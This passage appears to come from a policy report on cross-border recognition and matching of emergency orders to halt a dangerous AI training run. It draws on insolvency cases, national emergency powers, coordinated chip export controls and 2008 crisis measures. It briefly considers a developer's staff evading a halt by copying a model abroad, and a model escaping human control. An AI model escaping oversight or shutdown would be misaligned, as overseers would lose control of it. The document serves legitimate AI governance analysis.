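Three Arrows Capital, a cryptocurrency hedge fund, was a harder case because the liquidators needed the founders' cooperation. A court in the British Virgin Islands ordered its liquidation on 27 June 2022, and the liquidators filed in New York four days later, according to ABI. They obtained recognition on 28 July. Meanwhile, they told the court that they did not know where the founders were (Locke, 2022, *Where in the world are the Three Arrows Capital founders?*). Singapore police arrested one of them at an airport more than a year later, and he went to prison for failing to cooperate. Similarly, London engineers who disappeared with a copy of the model could use it for months before anyone caught them.

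### Limits between close allies

Countries that have adopted the Model Law do not always enforce one another's insolvency orders. In *Rubin and another v Eurofinance SA and others* (2012), an American bankruptcy court had ordered several people linked to a failed sales promotion, who had not taken part in the case, to repay about $10 million. The UK Supreme Court refused, by four to one, to enforce the judgment. English courts enforce a foreign judgment against a person only if that person was in the foreign country when the case began, took part in the case or had agreed to the court's authority. The majority saw no reason to relax this rule for insolvency, partly because other countries might not do the same for British judgments. They also held that the Model Law did not cover judgments against third parties.

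An English court can therefore help an American representative protect a bankrupt company's property in London and still refuse to make someone else obey an American judgment. It would probably refuse to enforce such a judgment against the London engineers if they had never worked in the United States and had ignored the proceedings there.

Under the English *Gibbs* rule, which dates from an 1890 case, a foreign insolvency proceeding cannot cancel a debt governed by English law unless the creditor takes part in it. Madaus (2018), in *The Rule in Gibbs*, criticises the rule as a way to protect local debt. The International Bank of Azerbaijan tried to get around it by asking an English court for a permanent stay, so that its English-law creditors could never collect. The court refused because the stay would have had the same effect as cancelling the debt, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's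 *Crossborder restructuring conundrum*.

Companies now deal with the *Gibbs* rule by going to court in each country. Mills & Reeve's *Sino-Ocean* (2025) describes a company with debts under both English and Hong Kong law that restructured them through two parallel cases, neither of which could take effect without the other. This arrangement is much like a matching order, because each court changed rights under its own law. It took months of planning and a company that wanted both cases to succeed.

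A provisional halt order is temporary, so it looks more like a stay than the cancellation of a debt. But after several renewals, an English court might treat it more like a cancellation, especially if the developer's customers had permanently lost what they had paid for.

In July 2026, the UK Supreme Court ruled in *Drelle v Servis-Terminal* that a creditor could start English bankruptcy proceedings based on a foreign judgment that no English court had recognised, as explained in Kobre & Kim's *UK Supreme Court Restores Creditor-Friendly Position on Use of Insolvency Proceedings* (2026). The ruling makes one part of cross-border enforcement easier, but it probably would not help the US government collect fines for defying a halt order, because English courts would still treat them as foreign penalties.

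### The worldwide American stay

The stay that follows recognition under Chapter 15 covers only property in the United States. When a company files for a full American bankruptcy instead, American law treats the stay as worldwide. A judge in New York cannot prevent a foreign court from seizing the company's property, but can punish the creditor who asked for the seizure. A foreign bank with an American branch would risk contempt fines that could exceed the debt it was trying to collect. AJOT's *The anatomy of a bankruptcy* attributes this power partly to the size of the American economy. Many foreign companies file in the United States, which they can often do if they have some property there.

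This threat is weak against a creditor with no American assets or business. AJOT doubts that a full American bankruptcy would have saved the Hanjin ships in Chinese ports. The threat of American fines for defying a halt order has the same weakness.

### Why a halt order is harder to recognise

Most people affected by a stay benefit from it. Creditors give up the chance to seize property first, but they usually recover more as a group if the business survives. Hanjin asked for the freeze, and cargo owners wanted the ships to unload. The suppliers who objected could still claim in Korea. A halt order, by contrast, takes value from the developer and benefits the public, and it may be impossible to prove afterwards that the danger was real. The developer would therefore have a lot of money at stake and would fight the order hard in court, whereas nobody opposed Hanjin at its final Australian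 hearing.

Stays are also easier to enforce than an AI halt because creditors usually need a court's help to seize property. A port judge can make a stay effective by refusing to arrest a ship. The London staff do not need a court's help to continue training, so a judge could not stop them by refusing it. Hanjin's captains tried to avoid countries that had not recognised the stay, whereas a developer that wanted to evade a halt would move its model to a country that had not recognised the halt.

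The American insolvency stay does not prevent government bodies from enforcing their regulatory powers. Gatti (2024) explains that courts generally apply this exception when the government acts to support public policy, but not when it tries to protect its own financial interests. A developer therefore could not escape a halt order by filing for bankruptcy. An American judge also could not use Chapter 15 to block a regulator on behalf of a foreign company.

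The exception also covers organisations acting under the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile. Congress could add a future international AI inspectorate in the same way, but this would only prevent bankruptcy from obstructing the inspectors. It would not make foreign halt orders enforceable. Although Chapter 15 is designed for cooperation, it expressly leaves the law on foreign tax and other public-law claims unchanged, so the usual reluctance to enforce them remains.

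### What a halt law could copy

The most useful part of the Model Law is temporary relief before full recognition. In the Friday example, a British statute could let an American representative apply directly to the High Court judge on call. Within hours, the judge could order the London staff to stop training, preserve the model and not transfer it. This would complement automatic recognition that lapses unless a minister confirms it, because staff who continued would be in contempt of an English court. The first American order for Hanjin was too narrow to bring in a single ship, so the judge's order should cover every site and copy from the start.

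The judge would need to check only a few conditions and would not have to assess the technical evidence that night. As under a law based on bank recognition, the judge would check that the order names the model and comes from an approved authority. The judge could also ask for a certified copy and for evidence that the developer has its centre of main interests in the issuing state. The test of main interests would help if two governments issued conflicting orders, and a developer would find it hard to get around by registering in a friendlier country.

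A narrow public-policy exception would stop the developer from reopening every question in London. But judges accept narrow exceptions in insolvency partly because a foreign court supervises the case. No court fully reviews a provisional halt order, so British judges would be more likely to accept a narrow exception for one if the statute guaranteed the developer a prompt hearing in the issuing state.

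Parliament would also have to decide who pays if the halt proves unjustified. English judges usually require private applicants for a temporary injunction to promise compensation, but often excuse British regulators from doing so. A mistaken halt could cost a developer billions of dollars, and the US government might refuse to make such a promise. Britain could pay into a shared fund with its allies instead, although ministers would then have a financial reason to hesitate.

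Finally, the British court would need to know when the foreign order had ended. The Model Law requires the representative to report such changes, but Hanjin's representative did not tell the Australian court that the Korean rescue had ended on 2 February 2017. The Australian protection remained in force until 28 March (Lloyd's Law Reporter, *Suk v Hanjin Shipping Co Ltd*, 2017), a delay longer than the full term of a provisional halt order.

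## Matching orders and coordinated export licensing

Parliament has not passed any of the recognition laws sketched so far, so British ministers who wanted to help on the Friday evening would have to issue a matching order under powers they already hold. Other allies are in the same position. The EU has a law specifically for AI models, but it probably does not cover a training run. The powers that could apply to one come mostly from general emergency laws.

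The table lists the most useful existing power in each of five places. The times are estimates based on the steps each law requires, assuming officials already believe the American evidence.

| Place | Law | Who decides | Likely time | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Weeks, or days if urgent | Deployment in the EU, but probably not training |
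| United Kingdom | Civil Contingencies Act 2004, Part 2 | The monarch on ministers' advice, or a senior minister alone | A day or two | Both, if the danger threatens the UK |
| Netherlands | Municipalities Act, Article 175 | The mayor, or the head of the regional safety authority | Hours to days | Both, at sites in the area |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act 2025 | The government, which can only investigate and advise | Depends on the developer | Neither, without the developer's consent |
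| Australia | Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, Part 3A | Minister for Home Affairs | Days | Both, but only at data centres the Act covers |

### What the EU can ask a developer to do

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under *Article 93* of the Act, it may ask a provider to meet its legal duties, to reduce a serious risk, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, changed other parts of the Act, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 shows no change to Article 93.

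The European Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk only after a technical evaluation. The Commission's *Article 92* allows independent experts to do the evaluation, with access to the model and its source code. Read literally, Article 93 does not require an evaluation before the Commission asks a provider to withdraw a model, so officials could rely on American evidence. The provider would still have a right to respond. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces a recital that gives model providers the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. Providers normally get at least ten working days to comment, but in an urgent case the Commission could act first and hear them afterwards.

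The larger problem is that these rules apply to providers that place models on the EU market, as a European Commission question-and-answer page explains. The Commission could therefore cut off European customers' access to a model. But a model still in training is not yet on the market, and the Act generally exempts research and development before release, so the Dutch machines in the Friday example could keep running.

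European regulators have interrupted AI training faster under data protection law. In August 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission asked the High Court in Dublin to stop the social network X from using European users' posts to train its Grok models. X agreed within days to suspend the practice. But the regulator relied on suspected misuse of personal data, and X could continue training Grok on other material. A Dutch regulator would need similar grounds to act against the developer, and evidence that the model was dangerous would not be enough.

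### Britain's emergency powers

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act lets the British government make temporary regulations that can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can. The monarch normally makes them on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can act alone if waiting would cause serious delay. The emergency must have occurred, be occurring or be "about to occur", and must threaten serious damage in the United Kingdom, for example through loss of life. The regulations could let officials enter the London site, disconnect the machines and confiscate them.

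Ministers could in principle do all this on the Saturday. They would then have to put the regulations before Parliament as soon as practicable, and both Houses would have to approve them within seven days. The regulations lapse after 30 days, but ministers can make new ones.

Ministers would find it much harder to show that an emergency was about to occur if the model might become dangerous only after months of further training. They would also need to explain why existing laws were inadequate, and a court could quash regulations that went too far. The government did not use Part 2 even for COVID-19. Instead, Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act 2020 within a week of its introduction, which suggests that ministers might prefer a new AI law if they had a few days to pass one.

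British emergency regulations would not help American prosecutors much. The crimes they create can carry at most three months in prison, and Britain extradites people to the United States only for conduct punishable by at least 12 months in prison under British law.

### The proposed power to shut down data centres

Some British parliamentarians have tried to give ministers a specific power over AI. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed it as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules on protecting essential computer systems. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists eleven other supporters: seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one member of Plaid Cymru and one independent. The Commons passed the bill on 16 June 2026 without the amendment. In August Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat,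 proposed a revised version in the House of Lords.

His clause, in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), would allow regulations giving the Secretary of State power to order the shutdown of data centres or widely used AI systems in an emergency. Operators would have to install equipment for carrying out an order, set up a secure channel to the government and hold regular exercises. These preparations could save hours in the Friday example. The Secretary of State would have to report to Parliament within seven days of a shutdown order. If officials intervened directly, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation.

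The clause expressly covers data centres used for training, but its definition of an emergency would often exclude a training run. The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer system had suffered a "security or operational compromise", that an AI system had contributed to it, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk.

Clement-Jones called the power a "vital safety net" for stopping a runaway system before it could compromise critical infrastructure, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argued that Sobel's version would help if someone were developing superintelligent AI on British soil, according to TechRound. Neither argument fits the wording well, because ministers could not act until an AI had helped to compromise at least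 one important system. Adding "or is about to suffer" would solve much of this problem.

The clause would also create a crime with a maximum sentence of two years in prison, which is long enough for extradition. The crime is breaking the rules on preparing for a shutdown or restarting after one. The clause does not expressly punish ignoring the shutdown order itself, though ministers could probably add that in the regulations. The crime would apply only to those who operate data centres or deploy AI on a large scale, so it might still not cover an engineer who only worked on the training run.

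The UK government rejected the proposal on 11 September. Lloyd (2026), in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*, reported the Cabinet Office's statement that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off". According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), its main reason was that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the same model remained available or was built elsewhere. This is a reasonable objection to Britain acting alone, but it is weaker against a matching order, because the United States would already have stopped the work in Virginia and the London machines would be half of what was left.

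### The government's own amendments

A government amendment to the same bill, listed in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee*, would also let ministers order companies that provide essential services to stop using a supplier's products if the products create a risk to national security. The supplier could be foreign. In urgent cases, ministers could extend the power to new companies immediately, and both Houses would have 28 days to approve the extension.

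With this power, ministers could tell energy companies and hospitals to disconnect a dangerous American model over a weekend. It would be much less useful against the London training run, because the orders go to a supplier's customers, and the developer is a customer of any data centre it rents, not its supplier.

Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a further government amendment, dated 19 October, that would help the government learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. It also reports that Britain would limit international information sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which would include the Netherlands and the United States but not Japan. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected that a new government clause would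 allow ministers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests of their models and penalise those that refused. Such tests could give British officials their own evidence for a matching order, but only if they had examined the model before the emergency.

The bill was still before Parliament on 16 November, with a major vote due on 24 November, according to Martin's *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (2026).

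### The Netherlands, Japan and Australia

In the Netherlands, mayors can act fastest. Article 175 of the Municipalities Act allows a mayor who seriously fears a disaster to give any order needed to limit the danger, even if it departs from ordinary legislation. If the danger extends beyond one municipality, the head of the regional safety authority can take over.

The Dutch government relied on regional emergency powers at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 15 March 2020 it closed all bars and restaurants at about an hour's notice, and the regional heads issued emergency rules to enforce the national measures. Lawyers criticised the legal basis, and parliament later replaced it with a dedicated law. A mayor might be able to close a data centre just as quickly, but a judge would ask why a training run was likely to cause a disaster.

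The Dutch economy minister also used an emergency law from 1952, the Goods Availability Act, against the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia on 30 September 2025. His order let him block decisions that could move the company's assets or know-how out of the country, while production continued. China then restricted exports of Nexperia's chips, carmakers warned of shortages, and the minister suspended the order in November. The Act exists to protect supplies of important goods, so it would be a poor basis for stopping a training run.

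Japan could offer the least help of the five. Its AI Promotion Act contains no penalties, although a developer with a business in Japan might choose to follow official advice. Under a separate 2025 law, Japanese police and armed forces can disable servers involved in serious cyberattacks. They could use this power against a model that was attacking other computers, but not to stop ordinary training.

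Australia has several large data centres, and its Security of Critical Infrastructure Act covers some of them. When a serious incident is happening or imminent, the Minister for Home Affairs can authorise an order to a company to do or stop doing something, but only if the company is unwilling or unable to deal with the incident and no other law offers a practical solution. Each authorisation lasts up to 20 days, and defying an order can lead to two years in prison. The Act covers data centres that serve governments or hold important data for other critical infrastructure, so it might not cover a site used only to train AI models.

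### How allies matched the American chip rules

The best-documented case of allies matching an American technology restriction involves chipmaking equipment. On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted the sale to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. American companies make much of this equipment, but advanced factories also need machines from the Dutch company ASML and from Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron and Nikon. Without Dutch and Japanese help, Chinese factories could still have bought those machines and used some of them in place of American ones.

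The three governments reached an unpublished understanding in late January 2023, almost four months after the American rules. The Dutch trade minister told parliament her plans in March, and Japan published a draft list of equipment at the end of that month. Japan's controls took effect on 23 July 2023, 289 days after the American ones, and the Dutch controls followed on 1 September, after 329 days. The Dutch delay was more than six times as long as a provisional halt order would last.

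Most of the delay came after the governments had agreed in principle. Officials had to draft technical lists, Japan consulted the public, and both countries gave companies about two months' notice of the final rules. Governments could shorten these steps in an emergency, and allies moved much faster against Russia in 2022. But nobody expected the chip rules to prevent an imminent disaster, so governments had little reason to skip the usual procedures.

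### What China bought in the meantime

China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third. Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment reached almost $5 billion in June and July, about 70 percent more than a year earlier. The rush to beat the deadline explains only part of this increase. ASML said it was filling older orders while other customers delayed theirs. Many of the machines were older types that the new rules did not cover, and ASML had licences to ship some restricted machines until the end of the year.

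The controls could not recover equipment that Chinese factories already had. In August 2023, days before the Dutch rules took effect, Huawei released a phone with an advanced chip that a Chinese company had made on older machines. A delay of even a few hours could similarly undermine an AI halt order, because the London staff could copy the model before a matching order arrived.

The national rules also differed in scope. The American rule named China and limited what American citizens could do for its advanced factories. Japan listed 23 types of equipment and the Netherlands a shorter list, and neither named China. Both decided licence applications case by case, whereas the United States normally refused those for advanced Chinese-owned factories. Dutch and Japanese engineers could still service some machines in factories where Americans could not work. Allies' halt orders could differ in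 similar ways, for example if the United States banned training and internal use while the EU only withdrew the model from sale.

Washington and its allies have been narrowing the differences between their export controls. In October 2023 the United States restricted sales of two older ASML machines to advanced Chinese factories, and the Netherlands took over the licensing of those machines almost eleven months later. In April 2025 the Dutch added some measuring and inspection equipment to their controls. That October, a committee of the US House of Representatives reported that Chinese companies had bought $38 billion of equipment from the five largest manufacturers in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022. Much of that trade was legal, but the committee complained that foreign companies could still make sales that American ones could not. In 2026 members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act,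 which would press allies to align their controls with American ones and extend American rules to the companies of allies that did not.

Matching was possible because so few countries make these machines that the United States needed only two other governments to cover most of the market. Training a frontier model has a similar bottleneck because it needs large data centres, but running a copy of a finished model does not.

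### Export licences for a halted model

Allies could use export licensing to make it harder for the staff to send a copy abroad. British and EU controls already apply to electronic transfers of sensitive software and technology as well as to physical goods. The Netherlands introduced its chip-equipment rules under an EU regulation that lets a member state add items to a national control list for reasons of public security. The Netherlands could list a named model the same way. Other member states can then require licences for exports of items on the Dutch list, so EU members can recognise each other's controls to a limited extent.

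Officials can act faster when they suspect that an export could contribute to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, because they can tell an individual company that it needs a licence even if the item is on no list. They could do this within hours, but the power does not cover the danger that a model might escape human control. Most transfers within the EU need no licence, so the staff could still send the model from Amsterdam to a data centre in Paris. An export ban would also not stop the Dutch training run, which can continue without anything crossing a border.

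When the United States extended its chip controls to more foreign-made equipment in December 2024, it exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan, which had comparable controls. A halt law could similarly suspend American penalties against a developer's foreign subsidiary once the host country had issued an equivalent halt order. Cloud providers and subsidiaries would then answer to one government instead of two, and would have a reason to ask their own ministers to act quickly.

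## Coordinated emergency measures in the 2008 financial crisis

In September 2008, regulators in 14 countries restricted short selling within six days, whereas Japan and the Netherlands took about ten months to match the American chip rules. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. In a "naked" short sale, the seller has not borrowed the shares. The American investment bank Lehman Brothers had gone bankrupt on 15 September, bank shares were falling around the world, and many officials blamed short sellers.

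### Six days of short-selling bans

On Thursday 18 September, Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) banned new short positions in 32 financial companies from the next day. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) followed that evening, after the American markets closed, with an immediate ban covering 797 financial stocks. *Shackling Short Sellers* (Boehmer, Jones and Zhang, 2013) gives this sequence, and Reuters' *US joins worldwide crackdown on short sellers* (2008) also describes the British regulator as the first to act. *Short-Selling Bans around the World* (Beber and Pagano, 2011) puts the United States first, perhaps because both bans took effect on the 19th.

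The table shows the dates that Beber and Pagano collected. Their data end in June 2009.

| Ban began (2008) | Countries | Shares covered | Ban ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September | United States, Canada | Financial | 8 October 2008 |
| 19 September | United Kingdom, Switzerland | Financial | 16 January 2009 |
| 19–20 September | Ireland, Luxembourg, Germany | Financial | After June 2009 |
| 22 September | Australia | All | 25 May 2009 |
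| 22 September | Italy, Netherlands | Financial, but all in Italy from 10 October | 1 June 2009 |
| 22 September | Belgium, France, Portugal | Financial | After June 2009 |
| 24 September | Spain | All | After June 2009 |
| 1 October | South Korea | All | Partly on 1 June 2009 |
| 8–26 October | Norway, Denmark, Austria | Financial | After June 2009 |
| 10 October | Greece | All | 1 June 2009 |
| 30 October | Japan | All | After June 2009 |

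The other ten countries and territories in the study, including Sweden, Finland, Singapore and Hong Kong, imposed no new ban. Hong Kong already prohibited naked short selling, so it had less reason to impose one.

The bans also differed in strictness. According to Mondaq, the British ban covered bets against a bank's shares made through any derivative, supposedly anywhere in the world, whereas the SEC had narrower powers. Germany banned only naked short sales. The Netherlands did the same for the first two weeks, then extended its ban to ordinary short sales. Australia's regulator announced a ban on naked short sales on the Friday and extended it to ordinary short sales before the markets opened on Monday, according to ASIC's *08-205 Covered short selling not permitted* (2008).

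Ontario followed the American order most closely. Its regulator banned short selling of certain financial companies listed in both Toronto and the United States, then updated its order to reflect changes the SEC made over the weekend, according to the *Summary of Actions Taken by Each Jurisdiction*. A British halt order could similarly follow changes to the American one, as long as a British minister approved each change.

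No international body organised these measures. On 22 September the committee of European securities regulators published a list of its members' measures but, according to DerivSource, did not compare them. IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, did not set up a task force on a consistent approach until November, according to *Iosco reports on short-selling regulation*.

The regulators could move quickly because they already had emergency powers. The SEC, for example, could restrict short selling for up to 30 days without asking Congress. Regulators could also see bank shares falling in their own markets, so British regulators did not have to persuade anyone that there was an emergency.

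Regulators in other countries also had a selfish reason to follow. Short sellers barred from London and New York might move to another market, and Investment Executive reports that Canadian regulators joined in to prevent this. An AI halt could create the opposite incentive. If the United States and Britain stopped a training run, a third country might welcome the developer's staff and investment.

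### What the bans achieved

The American ban stopped most short selling in large companies. Boehmer and colleagues used records of individual short sales and paired each of 727 banned stocks with a similar stock that the SEC never banned. In the largest quarter of the banned companies, short sales fell from 28.2 percent of trading to 6.6 percent, a drop of about 77 percent. Market makers, the dealers who stand ready to buy and sell shares, were exempt and probably accounted for most of the remaining short sales. The SEC could enforce the ban because short sales pass through brokers and exchanges that it regulates.

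The SEC's real aim was to prevent unjustified falls in share prices, and there is little evidence that it succeeded. The stocks on its original list rose by an average of 6.68 percent on the first day, compared with 3.48 percent for similar stocks. But the US Treasury announced a huge bank rescue the same day, which could explain the difference. The SEC had drawn up its list in a hurry, and the exchanges later added companies such as General Motors and General Electric, which had large finance businesses but were less likely to benefit from the rescue. Boehmer and colleagues studied 62 of these additions and found no rise in their prices. As a group, the added stocks did worse than similar stocks while the ban lasted.

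Beber and Pagano compared 16,491 stocks in 30 countries between January 2008 and June 2009. They found no sign that short-selling bans had supported prices outside the United States, and they found that the bans made shares more expensive to trade. Their main measure was the bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which investors can buy and sell a share. Full bans widened the spread by 1.98 percentage points, when the average was 4.05 percent. The effect fell to 0.46 points in a stricter comparison that adjusted for each day's conditions and used only countries whose bans were limited to financial stocks. Regulators tended to act when markets were in the most trouble, but the harm to trading remained after Beber and Pagano adjusted for this.

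The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, had promised in September that the ban would "restore equilibrium to markets". On 31 December he told Reuters that "on balance the commission would not do it again".

Regulators copied one another's short-selling bans within days, and the bans mostly failed. A halt order has a simpler aim, because stopping the work would remove much of the danger if the danger is real. But if allies matched American orders automatically, a mistaken order could close data centres in several countries before anyone had checked the evidence. This is a good reason to make a recognised order lapse after 72 hours unless a minister confirms it.

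### The joint interest-rate cut

Central banks coordinated more deliberately. On Saturday 4 October 2008, US Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke began phoning the heads of the European Central Bank (ECB) and the Bank of England to suggest cutting interest rates together, according to Lanman (2008). The three talked repeatedly until Monday. At 6 a.m. New York time on Tuesday, the heads of the Japanese and Canadian central banks joined a call to edit a joint statement that the Federal Reserve had drafted. The Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee unanimously approved the American cut that evening.

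The central banks published their decision at 7:00 on Wednesday morning, about four days after the first call and 25 hours after the call on the draft. The Federal Reserve's *FOMC statement* (2008) lists six central banks that cut rates: those of the United States, the euro area, Britain, Canada, Sweden and Switzerland. The Bank of Japan only expressed "strong support". China cut its rate separately the same day.

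If allies prepared matching halt orders on the same timetable after a Friday evening call, the orders would take effect on Tuesday evening, which would be fast for governments but too slow to prevent copying.

Each central bank voted on its own rate under its own law, so the coordinated rate cut resembled a set of matching orders. None needed permission from a minister or parliament, and each could meet whenever it wanted. The Bank of Canada's *Central Banks Announce Coordinated Interest Rate Reductions* (2008) gives 21 October as the bank's next scheduled decision date, almost two weeks after the cut. By contrast, a matching halt order in Britain would probably need a minister's decision.

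The central bankers involved already knew one another well. *Policy Coordination Among Central Banks* (Bernanke, 2008), a speech given that November, describes frequent phone calls and regular meetings where they compared their views of the economy. Laurence Meyer, a former Federal Reserve governor, told Bloomberg that the coordinated interest rate cut was less difficult than it looked because of this "continuous communication". No comparable group of officials has spent years comparing judgements about dangerous AI models.

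Even with these habits, Bernanke called coordinated monetary policy "quite rare". The central banks agreed to cut rates together in October partly because inflation was easing and their economies were slowing at the same time, which gave each its own reasons to cut. According to the Federal Reserve's minutes, its committee also expected a joint cut to do more for confidence than a cut by one country alone. European shares rose immediately after the announcement but fell back later that day, according to PBS's *Fed, European Banks Coordinate Interest Rate Cut* (2008). The fall is weak evidence that the cut failed, since lower interest rates take months to affect the economy.

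### The dollar swap lines

Many European banks had borrowed dollars to buy American investments and could no longer renew their loans. The European Central Bank could lend them unlimited euros but could not create dollars. The Federal Reserve therefore used swap lines, under which it gave another central bank dollars in exchange for that bank's currency, and the two later reversed the exchange. It opened the first of these lines in December 2007.

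On a conference call on 29 September 2008, the Federal Reserve's policy committee approved larger dollar swap lines with nine central banks. The limits ranged from $15 billion each for Denmark and Norway to $240 billion for the ECB, and totalled $620 billion. In mid-October the Fed removed the limits for the ECB and the central banks of Britain, Switzerland and Japan. By 14 November it had lines with 14 central banks. Their combined borrowing peaked at about $580 billion in December.

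Each foreign central bank chose which of its own banks received dollars from the Federal Reserve's swap lines and judged their collateral. Bernanke explained that the local central bank knew those banks best. A halt arrangement could divide the work in a similar way. American officials would supply evidence about the model, and British officials, who know the local sites and their operators, would carry out the halt. But the swap lines were much easier for allies to accept than a halt order would be, because they supplied money that the allies badly needed.

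### Barclays and Lehman

American officials asked Britain for a much more costly favour on the weekend of 13 and 14 September, just before Lehman went bankrupt. They hoped that the British bank Barclays would buy most of Lehman, with other Wall Street banks paying for the assets Barclays did not want. But the sale would take weeks to complete, and nobody would trade with Lehman in the meantime unless a stronger bank guaranteed its trades. Under London's listing rules, Barclays needed its shareholders' approval to give such a guarantee, and there was no time for a vote before the markets opened on Monday.

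The FSA could have waived the vote, but on Sunday it made clear that it would not. It worried that the guarantee might bring down Barclays too, and British ministers did not want taxpayers to pay for an American failure. In March the US government had lent about $29 billion to help JPMorgan Chase buy another failing bank, Bear Stearns, but it was not offering public money this time. Lehman filed for bankruptcy early on Monday.

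American and British officials still disagree about who was to blame. Henry Paulson, the US Treasury secretary, told bankers that weekend that the British had let them down. British officials later said they had never received a complete proposal to approve. British regulators did not stop a narrower deal two days later, in which Barclays agreed to buy Lehman's main American business out of bankruptcy without guaranteeing the whole company.

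This refusal is better evidence about halt orders than the short-selling bans or the rate cut. Those measures show how quickly regulators can act when they want to, but none of them required a country to close one of its leading industries. In the Lehman case, Britain was asked to take a large risk with one of its biggest banks and refused, even though it was a close ally of the United States and the two governments were in constant contact. An order to close a major AI data centre could put ministers in a similar position. They might be more willing to comply if the United States offered to share the cost, which it would not do for Barclays.

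### The Irish guarantee and the Icelandic freeze

Governments also made emergency decisions that harmed their neighbours. On the night of 29 September, Irish ministers decided to guarantee the deposits and most of the debts of six banks for two years. The guarantee covered about €440 billion, more than twice the size of the Irish economy. Ireland had not consulted its European partners, and British officials complained that savers were moving money from British banks to Irish ones.

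Other governments soon felt they had to respond. On 4 October the leaders of France, Germany, Britain and Italy met in Paris and promised to cooperate. The next day the German government announced that all private savings in Germany were safe. On 7 October EU finance ministers agreed to raise minimum deposit insurance from €20,000 to €50,000, and on 12 October the euro-area countries agreed on common principles for rescuing banks. Ireland pushed its neighbours into acting without their consent, because they could lose deposits if they did nothing. The United States could not count on similar pressure after a halt, since a country that refused to join might gain computing business.

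Britain acted alone against Iceland on 8 October, the same day as the joint rate cut. The Icelandic bank Landsbanki had just failed, and about 300,000 British savers had more than £4 billion in its online Icesave accounts. The British government feared that Iceland would protect its own savers and leave British ones with nothing. The Treasury froze Landsbanki's UK assets with an order that took effect ten minutes after an official signed it.

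The Treasury froze Landsbanki's assets under Part 2 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001. Icelanders were furious that a NATO ally had used an anti-terrorism law against them, although Part 2 does not require a link to terrorism. Britain lifted the freeze in June 2009, but the dispute over who should compensate the savers lasted much longer. Icelandic voters rejected two repayment deals, and in 2013 the court of the European Free Trade Association ruled in Iceland's favour. The British government eventually recovered its money from Landsbanki's remaining assets.

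The same Act might help in the Friday example. It allows a freeze if the Treasury reasonably believes that someone resident abroad is likely to threaten the lives or property of people in the United Kingdom. An American developer could meet this test if the evidence of danger was strong. An order would prohibit people in Britain from making funds available to the developer, and the Act defines funds so broadly that they might include electricity or computing services. Parliament would have 28 days to approve the order. A court might find that using the Act this way stretched it too far, but ministers could issue the order within hours, and a supplier that obeyed it could cut off the London site.

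### Short-selling bans in 2011 and 2020

The European Union later tried to make short-selling bans more consistent, and created the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) in January 2011. When bank shares fell again that August, ESMA published a joint announcement on the evening of the 11th that Belgium, France, Italy and Spain would restrict short selling of financial stocks from the following day. Greece had banned short selling of all shares three days earlier. ESMA could not make other countries join, and the Netherlands and Britain declined to take part. Germany relied on a ban on naked sales that it had introduced alone in 2010.

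An EU regulation has governed short-selling bans since November 2012. A national regulator must normally notify the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and its counterparts at least 24 hours before a ban starts, although it can give less notice in an emergency. ESMA then has 24 hours to publish an opinion on whether the ban is necessary. The regulator can ignore the opinion but must explain why. ESMA can also impose a ban itself if a threat crosses borders and national regulators have not dealt with it. Britain asked the EU's Court of Justice to strike down this power and lost in 2014.

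European countries used the regulation during the COVID-19 pandemic. Italy and Spain banned short selling of selected shares for one day, 13 March 2020. By 18 March, Austria, Belgium, France, Greece, Italy and Spain had longer bans covering all shares. They all ended their bans on 18 May. In 2008, by comparison, some countries dropped their bans after less than three weeks, while others kept them for more than nine months.

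The regulation probably helped the six countries use similar rules and end their short-selling bans together, but it did not produce wider agreement. Germany, the Netherlands and Britain, which was still following EU rules after Brexit, again refused to ban short selling of their own shares. ESMA approved the national bans but did not use its power to impose one across the EU. It did halve the size at which investors everywhere in the EU had to report short positions to regulators.

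Britain did help with the first Italian and Spanish bans, however. On 13 March its regulator banned short selling of the same shares in Britain for the day, though it saw no need to do so for British shares. The regulation provided a procedure for this, and Britain had little to lose because the ban was short and concerned other countries' companies. An AI agreement could include a similar procedure, but Britain would lose much more from a halt at the London site than from the one-day ban.

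## Sanctions on Russia in 2022: speed and leakage

More than 30 countries joined the sanctions on Russia within hours of its invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, even though the sanctions cost them far more than a one-day ban on short sales. Each government acted under its own law, which makes the sanctions the largest known case of matching orders. The governments could act this quickly because they had prepared for months. But Russia continued to buy many of the forbidden goods through countries outside the coalition, and a halt order might fail with that much leakage.

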